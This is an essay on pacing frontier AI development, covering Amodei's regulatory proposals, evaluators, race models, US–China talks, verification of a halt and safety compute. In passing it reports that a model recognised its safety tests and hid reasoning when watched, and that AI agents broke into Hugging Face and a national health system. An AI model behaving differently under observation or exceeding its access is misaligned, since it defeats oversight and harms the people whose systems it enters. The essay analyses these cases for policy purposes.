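Amodei wants Congress to apply five requirements to frontier companies:

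1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps improve its successors.
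5. The government can block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei made a narrower proposal in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for a system modelled on the FAA. Outsiders would test models trained with more than a set amount of compute for cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could then block deployment. The November outline extends that power to training and internal use. This is a large change because recursive self-improvement would happen inside companies whether or not they released anything.

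Some commentators would still regulate only releases. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece, compares AI companies with pharmaceutical laboratories, which may develop dangerous compounds but must prove that a drug is safe before selling it. But an unreleased AI model, unlike an untested drug, can help its developers build the next one. It can also do harm before release, as when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that holding models back from the public isn't pacing, since it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. It also describes US regulation as heading toward such limits on release.

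Mandatory tests can give unclear results. According to Rodriguez, GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She says that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI then released it. Under Amodei's second principle, the government would have to find an unacceptable risk before it could stop such a release. His fifth principle puts more of the burden on the company, which would have to improve its safeguards before passing the threshold.

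The thresholds are therefore important, but Amodei gives no values for them. According to Diario TI, he would leave them to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, a US government body that tests AI models. He prefers thresholds to caps on compute, which could hold back a company with good safeguards as much as one with none. Lifland prefers the caps, for much the same reasons as Westover. A compute cap will sometimes stop safe work, while a capability threshold will fail if the tests miss a dangerous ability or the agency accepts inadequate safeguards, so the choice depends on which mistake seems worse.

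### Embedded evaluators

Most of these rules depend on someone who can see what happens inside the company. Embedded evaluators would work there permanently to check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Diario TI reports that Amodei bases this arrangement on banking supervision.

The AI Futures Project describes more specific checks. To verify a compute floor, auditors could compare a company's stated use of compute with the jobs actually running. Devices on the network could measure compute use more directly but might expose customers' data. AI models could help with the inspection, and the auditors could erase the models' memory afterwards to protect trade secrets. If penalties were severe enough, staff interviews and strong protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify compute floors.

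Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators since his September essay, but thezvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet delivered the full access it promised. A commenter on the August proposal published by the AI Futures Project points out a deeper weakness. A company can cooperate while the findings do it little harm, then narrow the evaluators' access when an audit would constrain its training. Another commenter replies that bank examiners have a legal right of access and can arrive unannounced, and that banks can't really refuse them. A law could give AI evaluators the same powers, and this may be the most useful thing it could do, since the companies already accept the idea in principle.

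### What existing law allows

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no further preparation. This is technically feasible, at least for a full pause, but the government's legal authority to do it is doubtful. A comment on the project's post points out that no federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training or capability caps, which leaves two general laws that a president might try to use.

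The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict certain transactions in a declared emergency. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs, partly because no earlier president had used it that way. Nobody has used it to slow a technology either. The Defense Production Act allows the government to direct resources in the interest of national defence. It is meant to increase production, so a court might well reject an order that data centres do less. No court has tested the commenter's argument, but it is more specific than the claim it answers.

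The government also has informal power, since companies may comply with its requests. OpenAI delayed and restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns. One reader cites such episodes as proof that the executive can stop a release without a statute, but a court might not uphold an order against a company that refused, and officials might not learn in time about a model that the company was using only internally.

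State laws mostly require disclosure. Another commenter notes that California's SB 53 makes large developers submit quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act gives the state's financial regulator oversight of frontier AI. These laws help officials anticipate danger but don't give them a general power to halt training.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei sees it as support for steps like his embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company can still narrow an auditor's access.

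The European Union has firmer powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act is aimed at models on the European market and exempts research and development before a model is released there. A company that kept a dangerous model in its own laboratory might therefore fall largely outside the act.

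### Bills and the time they take

The most far-reaching bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts. The bill would not by itself control how quickly developers build the models that come before superintelligence.

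Amodei's principles are an outline rather than a bill, and Anthropic's own drafting has differed from them on state AI laws. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that a draft bill from Anthropic that became known in October would have overridden those laws. The November essay says that federal law should mainly set a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says the company's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, whatever its essays recommend. The text of the next draft will be better evidence of Anthropic's position than either essay.

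The commenter who doubts the existing statutes thinks a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Congress would have to pass it, fund and staff an agency, and then wait one to two years for public consultation on the details. The AI Futures Project's members expect AI to automate software engineering between 2027 and 2030, so the rule could easily arrive too late. Another reader replied that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the September 2001 attacks and during the pandemic. A law can pass quickly after a shock, but the inspectors and measurements it relies on take longer to put in place, which is a good reason to begin pilots now. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety floor of 5% to 20%.

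The political prospects may change soon, because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, as *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes. It also links to news of a lawsuit seeking to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI.

### Gaming, capture and arbitrary power

Companies have already shown how they might meet a rule on paper. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He worries that any developer could game a required risk report, and that outsiders could do no more than notice. Independent audits, which he supports, would make such gaming harder, as would rules about things an inspector can count, such as the share of compute serving customers or the number of days since training ended.

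A second complaint is that the largest companies would write rules that keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that regulation aimed at firms with many lawyers helps those firms shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reports. Amodei answers that smaller companies would be exempt. This protects start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but not a start-up trying to reach the frontier. The 70% customer floor would be especially hard on such a company, which may have a large computing cluster and few customers. A waiting period would do less to protect incumbents because it applies equally to every company's new models. Legislators who chose compute floors could phase them in for newcomers, but this would add another rule that companies could exploit.

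Le Pogam objects mainly to the regulator, arguing that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is unfair to the proposals as a whole, because in June Amodei limited the blocking power to four named risks and asked for protection against political favouritism, and in November he asked for a well-defined administrative process. But Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He supports the blocking power anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

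In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are less sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm a badly run regulator could do. They want the government to prepare first and to avoid creating institutions that are likely to be misused. If automated research later passed a danger threshold, they would give companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This gives officials less power over individual companies, but an incentive may not stop a company that expects to gain a large advantage by going ahead.

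The AI Futures Project accepts that its risk ceiling would be the easiest of its options for a hostile government to abuse. Officials could pressure assessors to rate a disfavoured company as dangerous, and the company would struggle to prove bias. A compute floor applies the same percentage to everyone, so favouritism would require inspectors to ignore a measurable violation. A fixed waiting period has much the same advantage. These blunter rules will sometimes hold back harmless work, but they are safer to entrust to a new agency whose competence and independence are untested.

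## Rival developers, China and the checking of an international halt

A law that slowed every American AI company would not bind developers abroad. Opponents of a pause argue that it would hand the lead to whoever kept going. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up the objection as "if we don't build it, then they will". The strength of this objection depends on how dangerous the race is, how far ahead the leader is, and whether each side can tell what the other is doing.

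### The race as a game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses the following payoffs for a game in which two developers repeatedly choose between working carefully and racing. Each number is what the developer in the left-hand column receives per round.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer races | 2.4 | 2 |

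A developer scores more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both developers also score more if both race than if both are careful, so without any danger neither has a reason to want a pause. Over the experiment's whole race, two careful players expect 59 points each, while two racing players each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. But once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%, both would do better to be careful.

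In that experiment, the risk falls only on the player who takes it. An AI catastrophe would also hit a rival who had been careful. To see what difference this makes, take the payoffs for a single round and suppose that a catastrophe wipes out both developers' payoffs, with the same probability whether one of them races or both do:

- Below a 50% risk, both developers prefer a race to a joint pause.
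- Between 50% and 58%, both would prefer a joint pause, but each gains by racing if the other pauses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off.
- Above 58%, each wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

The percentages depend on arbitrary payoffs, but the difference between the last two cases matters for any agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating. In the last case, each side mainly needs to be confident that the other has stopped, so reliable checking might be enough.

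In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these answers as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

### What the formal models find

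In an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), developers decide only once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Fudenberg and Koh point out that such a model can't show whether a developer would slow down after seeing a rival do so.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though AGI has become a bad bet for all of them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would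 hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

The same model also provides a reply to the objection. If one company can convincingly commit to slower and safer work, its rivals should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. Most of the pauses in 2026 were unconvincing commitments because rivals could not check them. The model also suggests that compute limits could backfire. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model, but when there are only a few firms, it can also lower the risk because each has enough to pursue both speed and safety.

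*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that watch each other and cannot restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they stop at a predictable point once the danger outweighs the profit from going further. If detection is slow enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Disaster is also certain if each firm is sufficiently convinced that the other will never stop. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait to see the other stop first.

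A second model, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction $g$ of the fastest possible speed of development, and disaster can happen only while capability is ahead of safety. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ whenever capability is ahead. Two evenly matched firms then both earn more by keeping to the speed of safety research than by racing if

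$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Here $\alpha-\beta$ is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race. The right-hand side is the profit growth they give up by slowing down. For example, if racing doubles profits every year and safety research moves at half the full speed of development, pacing benefits the firms only when racing carries at least a 29% chance of disaster per year. The figure is high because these firms care only about their own profits. A government that also counted its citizens' lives would have reason to slow down at a much lower risk.

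When the hazard is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own plan. At intermediate levels both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Since companies now use their newest models internally before releasing them, this is a good argument for disclosing internal capabilities.

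Fudenberg and Koh think both of their models might also apply to the United States and China. Other researchers have modeled countries directly, and they disagree about where competition leads. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, observes that standard investment theory predicts delay under this much uncertainty, yet both countries have accelerated. Tan explains this as a contest to move first, in which the prospect of shared ruin doesn't deter either side. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The result depends on the gap between the two countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence and how uncertain the technology is. Nobody has good measurements of the last three, but the gap is easier to estimate, at least roughly.

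### How much delay each lead allows

Amodei says the leading American companies are a few months apart. A company with that lead could stop completely for about that long before losing it, assuming its rivals continue at the same speed.

The lead over China is longer. The AI Futures Project estimates it at about 4 to 8 months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), so Chinese companies would have less to copy if American models stopped improving.

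Together, these estimates imply that without new American models to learn from, China would advance at one third to two thirds of the current American speed. The table uses the middle of that range and an assumed six-month gap.

| American speed, compared with today | Months until China catches up | Delay to American progress by then |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 12 | 12 months |
| One quarter | 24 | 18 months |
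| One half | Never | No fixed limit |

The last two rows are probably too optimistic. Chinese companies could still copy American advances if the American frontier slowed, and their own research may accelerate as their models improve. The AI Futures Project itself expects that slowing down alone would give the United States at most a year or so. That is just enough for the 12 months of learning in Gan's main policy, with no margin for error in the estimate of the lead.

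The risk of theft strengthens the argument for slowing down. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign state. If they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. A company that slowed development while quickly improving its security could therefore end up with a larger lead when the lead matters most. Anthropic likewise gave protecting its weights as a reason for delaying pretraining.

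The project adds that the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. But officials would have to judge when that was about to happen from estimates that are uncertain by several months, and American companies would then be rushing through the most dangerous stage of development. Slowing down still seems reasonable while the lead lasts, but it gives the United States limited time to reach an agreement with China. The project thinks an agreement could provide years of additional time, and potentially decades.

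### How inspectors could check a halt

Proposals for an international halt focus on computing power because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find a new algorithm. New chips are the easiest to track. Factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, to make the most advanced ones, so inspectors would know which factories to watch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking each chip from the factory through every sale, keeping a global register, and requiring sellers to verify their customers. Chips sold before the register began would be much harder to trace.

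Next, owners would have to declare their data centres. Inspectors could compare the declarations with the register and with electricity use. A large number of missing chips would suggest a hidden site. The AI Futures Project calls such unmonitored computing power "dark compute" and wants governments to start preventing it now.

An agreement would also need to limit the size of training runs, which most proposals measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations in a run. MIRI's draft agreement requires monitoring of runs from $10^{22}$ FLOP and bans those above $10^{24}$. A run at that limit costs about $1 million. The limit is a tenth of the threshold for stricter duties in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about four times the limit.

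MIRI doesn't consider the frontier models that existed when it wrote the draft dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the limit below the computation used to train them because nobody knows how much a superintelligent model would need, and because algorithms may improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI cites, a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would achieve in two years what takes $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP now, more than twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1.

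Such a low limit is hard to enforce. MIRI would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used to train AI, and calculates that 16 of them would take 730 days to reach the limit. MIRI admits that inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters that small. They would have a better chance of finding a cluster of a thousand, but they would have to find it quickly, because at the same rate per chip it would reach the limit in about 12 days.

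One reader of MIRI's explanation thinks superintelligence might need only $10^{20}$ FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100. If so, counting chips would not prevent it, and only restrictions on research could help. MIRI's agreement includes such restrictions. Monitored runs could use only algorithms that predate the agreement, and inspectors could check those algorithms against a list.

Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange much more data than running it for customers does, so devices that measure network traffic could help inspectors tell the two apart. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because much of it consists of running the model on practice tasks, which looks similar to running it for customers.

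Hardware controls could reduce the need for inspections. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that stop after a set number of operations, need a new licence to continue, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. Someone with months of physical access to a chip might still get around these controls, so a government would want to combine them with inspections.

### Three plans for a halt

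*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out MIRI's strategy, "Off Switch and Halt". The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world stop AI development when it chose. The Halt would follow if the world later decided to use it, and would last until developers had justified confidence that they could proceed without catastrophe, which could take decades.

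Separating the two helps because governments that disagree about the danger could still agree to build the means to stop. Barnett and Scher compare their strategy with a US government race for dominance, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They rate only theirs as having a low risk of losing control of AI. These ratings are their own judgement, and they concede a medium risk that a halt would lock in a harmful political order.

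The Compute Pause Button, proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, is narrower and would stop only training runs above a compute limit, which an expert panel would lower as algorithms improved. The plan combines hardware controls, chip tracing, and legal measures such as export controls and production quotas. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare it to taxation, in which the law sets a rate, employers withhold the money and auditors check afterwards. They explain how each measure could work in more detail than Barnett and Scher do in setting out MIRI's strategy, but under their plan a developer could keep improving models below the limit.

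Plan A is the international proposal in *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from the AI Futures Project. It would control the pace of AI development without necessarily halting it. Data centres would be modified so that they could run models but not train them, and developers would publish all their AI research. Publication makes cheating easier to notice, but it also gives any cheater the latest algorithms.

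Plan A discusses what happens if the agreement collapses more than the other two do. It warns that a compute overhang could then drive a very fast race, so it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which, as the name suggests, both sides would stand to lose their chips. This might deter cheating, but a false alarm could be extremely damaging. If governments had to act without preparation, Plan A says each country might need to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily.

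### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator would need to go from what an agreement permits to a dangerous capability. Negotiators used the idea in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, a simple version is

$$B = \frac{W}{m}$$

where $W$ is the number of months of work remaining at the speed of unaided researchers, and $m$ is how many times faster the permitted models make that work. A higher permitted level shortens breakout time in two ways, since less work remains and the available models are better at doing it.

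Suppose a violator has 24 months of unaided work left and the permitted models double its speed. Breakout then takes 12 months. If negotiators instead allow models that are six months' work closer to danger and triple the speed, breakout takes $18/3 = 6$ months. This modest increase in the permitted level halves the time available to catch the violator. The numbers are invented, but the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic suggests the effect is already substantial. Uranium has no such effect, since having some of it doesn't speed up enriching the rest.

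An agreement works only if breakout takes longer than detecting the violation and responding to it. If inspectors need three months to find a hidden project and governments need another four to agree on what to do, a six-month breakout time is too short. Since nobody can predict AI progress precisely, negotiators who want one year of warning should probably aim for two or three.

MIRI's low training limit would lengthen breakout time, but by less than it appears if a violator could still use stronger existing models. A leaked algorithm would shorten breakout time. An agreement therefore needs a way to tighten its limits, which might include deleting the weights of the strongest unpublished models.

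### The US–China talks

American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments agreed on the substance and expected the next exchange by the end of November.

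Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the incident channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious problems. Either measure would be a small step, but shared tests might help them agree on which models are dangerous.

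Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The most definite result was an understanding that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI, which Bessent described the next day (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Trump told NBC that both leaders thought some minimal safeguards would be good, but when asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report citing Reuters). None of these statements commits either country to limit training, declare its data centres or admit inspectors.

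Xi has said that China and the United States should coordinate to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). China also objects to American limits on chips. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the US Commerce Department tightened those limits three days before the summit, including for Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad, and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

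At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said the United States and China could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred abbreviation for AI. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a Chinese state media report, carries the remarks, citing CBS News. It also quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, who thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. That would fit an incident channel or shared tests, but is much harder to reconcile with a halt, which would stop the United States from extending its lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

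### Which checks already exist

Governments could use some parts of a verification system now, but most of it would need further development or international agreement.

| Part of the system | State at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export licences for advanced chips | In use by the United States, without mutual inspection |
| Legal thresholds for training compute | In force in the EU and California, where they trigger duties but don't ban training |
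| Outside evaluators in AI companies | Partial access at some American companies |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September |
| Software proofs of what a chip has computed | At most prototypes for frontier training |
| Network monitoring and data centres that can't train models | Proposed; the equipment still needs development |
| Compute caps and licences built into chips | Proposed; not ready for general use |
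| Global chip register, declared data centres and international inspections | Proposed |

The software proofs rely on two techniques. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it ran. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation followed a rule, without revealing the contents of the computation. Both work in other areas of computing. The AI Futures Project thinks they could help check American companies, which are unlikely to tamper physically with their own data centres. A state might do so, so the project wants more tamper-resistant hardware before an international agreement depends on it.

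A chip register needs less new technology than the hardware controls do, but it becomes harder to set up with every month that sales go unrecorded. American export controls may make this harder still. Trump acknowledges that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to supply them. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind, but he said so while defending the restrictions. As Chinese factories improve, American sales records will cover a smaller share of the world's chips, and any count will depend more on inspections that China has not agreed to.

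## Moving compute and staff from capability to safety work

A slowdown frees chips and researchers, whether a company slows down alone, under a law or under a treaty, and somebody has to decide how to use them. In Gan's model, a pause does far more good if the freed compute goes to safety research than if it goes to customers. Leaving the chips idle would be no safer than serving customers and would earn nothing.

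### What a developer can redirect

Compute is the quickest resource to move because the same chips can run many kinds of work. The AI Futures Project distinguishes between using compute for experiments that solve a safety problem in advance and using more of it to protect a model while it runs, for example by monitoring it more closely. Experiments can produce knowledge that protects every later model, while monitoring protects only the models it covers and uses compute for as long as it continues.

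Researchers take longer to move than compute. A pretraining specialist understands how a model acquires its abilities but may never have designed a test for deception. Money is more flexible because a company can spend it on hiring, chips or outside groups. The AI Futures Project's plan for a minimum share of compute to go to safety would let a company donate that compute to independent nonprofits, so that people outside the company could also investigate its products. A company usually has to move these resources together, since a hundred new alignment researchers can't do much without chips for their experiments.

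### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they moved

In the months before December 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports that they came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Another 100 or more are now moving, including some senior technical team leaders. Taking people from the teams that build and run the models should add to safety work and, unlike hiring new safety staff, slow capability work a little.

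The LinkedIn figures used to tally the July letter's signatories suggest that Anthropic has around 5,400 employees. If so, the two moves together involve perhaps 3% of them. The share of technical staff must be higher, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the figures needed to calculate it, or the number of people who worked on safety before. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them, but that phrase is too vague to base an estimate on.

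Some of the new work is hard to classify as safety or capability work. To improve security, Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading on the day of the announcement, as investors noticed what this might mean for software companies. Replacing outside software may well remove a route for attackers, but it also looks like ordinary product development.

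According to the newsletter The Deep View, Sam Altman told TIME that OpenAI had moved a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment research and monitoring as part of the August slowdown. "Significant", like Amodei's "substantial", doesn't specify an amount. Altman also said that the company's most powerful models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than expected, so the decision was not only a response to the attack on Hugging Face.

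OpenAI does give a figure for monitoring, which Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The 20% is relative to the compute used by the monitored models, so if those models used 30 of every 100 chips, monitoring would need about 6 more. People can easily mistake the figure for a fifth of the company's resources. The full headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* contains that mistake, although the article corrects it and adds that the overhead varies with the workload. OpenAI requires monitoring for reinforcement learning and for evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and whenever anyone runs Astra.

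No outside auditor has published a check of these shifts, so outsiders can't tell whether the reassigned engineers still spend part of their week on their old projects, whether new hires have replaced them, or whether they will go back in January. The companies' record is a reason to want a check. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the Australian government said in September that OpenAI had taken 84 days to notify it that the company's agents had broken into the national health-care system.

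In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team for aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team ten months later. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share. Because the pledge had no yearly schedule and no outside monitor, nobody could show that OpenAI was breaking it while the team still existed.

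### The request for one third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

The 2026 figures are hard to compare with Bengio and Hinton's third, which is a share of the whole research budget. Anthropic has announced a change in staffing, and OpenAI an addition to the cost of running certain models. "Ethical use" also covers more than alignment and security. Outsiders could tell how close a company was to a third only if it published its total research spending and the safety part of it.

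Gan's model gives a rough idea of what raising safety's share of research compute to a third might achieve. At full speed, the developer in the model gives safety about an eleventh. Raising that to a third, without taking compute from customers, would give safety 18% of all compute and capability 37%. Safety knowledge would then grow about 1.5 times as fast, and development would take just under 20 months instead of 18. By the end, the hazard from the most capable model would be roughly a third of what it would otherwise have been. That is a large benefit for a short delay, but it depends on Gan's guess about how productive safety research is, and on the extra money actually being spent on safety.

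### The Institute for Progress's version of pacing

The August 2026 report by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes redirecting resources the core of pacing. Officials would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift resources towards wider use of existing AI, such as serving customers or building scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. The incentives could also favour making models safer or making society better able to withstand what models can do.

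IFP doesn't think that automated research justifies such a shift yet. It recommends preparing for one, and judges near-term policies by five criteria. A policy should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks turn out to be unlikely;
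4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
5. avoid creating a regulator that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

The third criterion lets people who disagree about the danger support the same preparations. The evidence IFP had in August was mixed. In a simple forecast, METR projected that AI would do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in capabilities. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

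The fourth is harder to satisfy. If officials rely on what companies disclose about their own research, a candid company will appear to cross a threshold before a secretive one does. IFP would reduce this problem with more disclosure, including how each company divides its compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning, other research and commercial use. But its example categories don't include safety research, so a company could publish this breakdown without revealing whether it had redirected anything to safety.

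IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines in advance for dividing resources between capability research and work on alignment, monitoring and control, and for reassigning researchers and chips while keeping AI companies commercially viable. IFP considers the planning more important than following the plan exactly, which seems sensible given how little anyone knows about the conditions in which officials would use it.

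A weakness in the scheme is that it treats wider use and safety research as alternatives. Safety research brings in little revenue, so a company free to choose would probably send most of its chips to customers. That would slow the riskiest research and spread AI's benefits, and defenders could use the extra access to find flaws in their own software. But if Gan is even roughly right, this choice would give up most of the reduction in risk. An incentive scheme would need to reward safety research more than sales.

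### Why safety work is hard to recognise

Any such reward requires someone to decide what counts as safety work. The AI Futures Project expects this to be very difficult for a regulator, partly because companies know far more about their research than outsiders do, and partly because most projects will mix safety and capability work.

Safety research can also advance capability, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop it as a way to teach machines goals that are hard to write down, so an auditor reading the project proposal could honestly have approved it as safety research. When OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of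 the original with 175 billion. The method made models follow instructions better and refuse some harmful requests. It also made ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted, and so helped start the race that companies now say they want to slow.

Measuring safety results has a similar flaw, because a company could improve some scores just by building a stronger model. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave dozens of language models ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score. Models with higher capability scores also tended to score higher on several popular safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. But scores for social bias had little to do with capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, stronger models looked more dangerous.

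The models in that study are now old, but researchers can still use its method. They can also design tests that separate the two qualities. In the MASK benchmark, which some of the same researchers published in 2025, a model first answers a neutral question meant to reveal what it believes, and is then pressured to say something else. A wrong answer that matches the model's belief doesn't count as a lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which suggests that honesty needs separate research.

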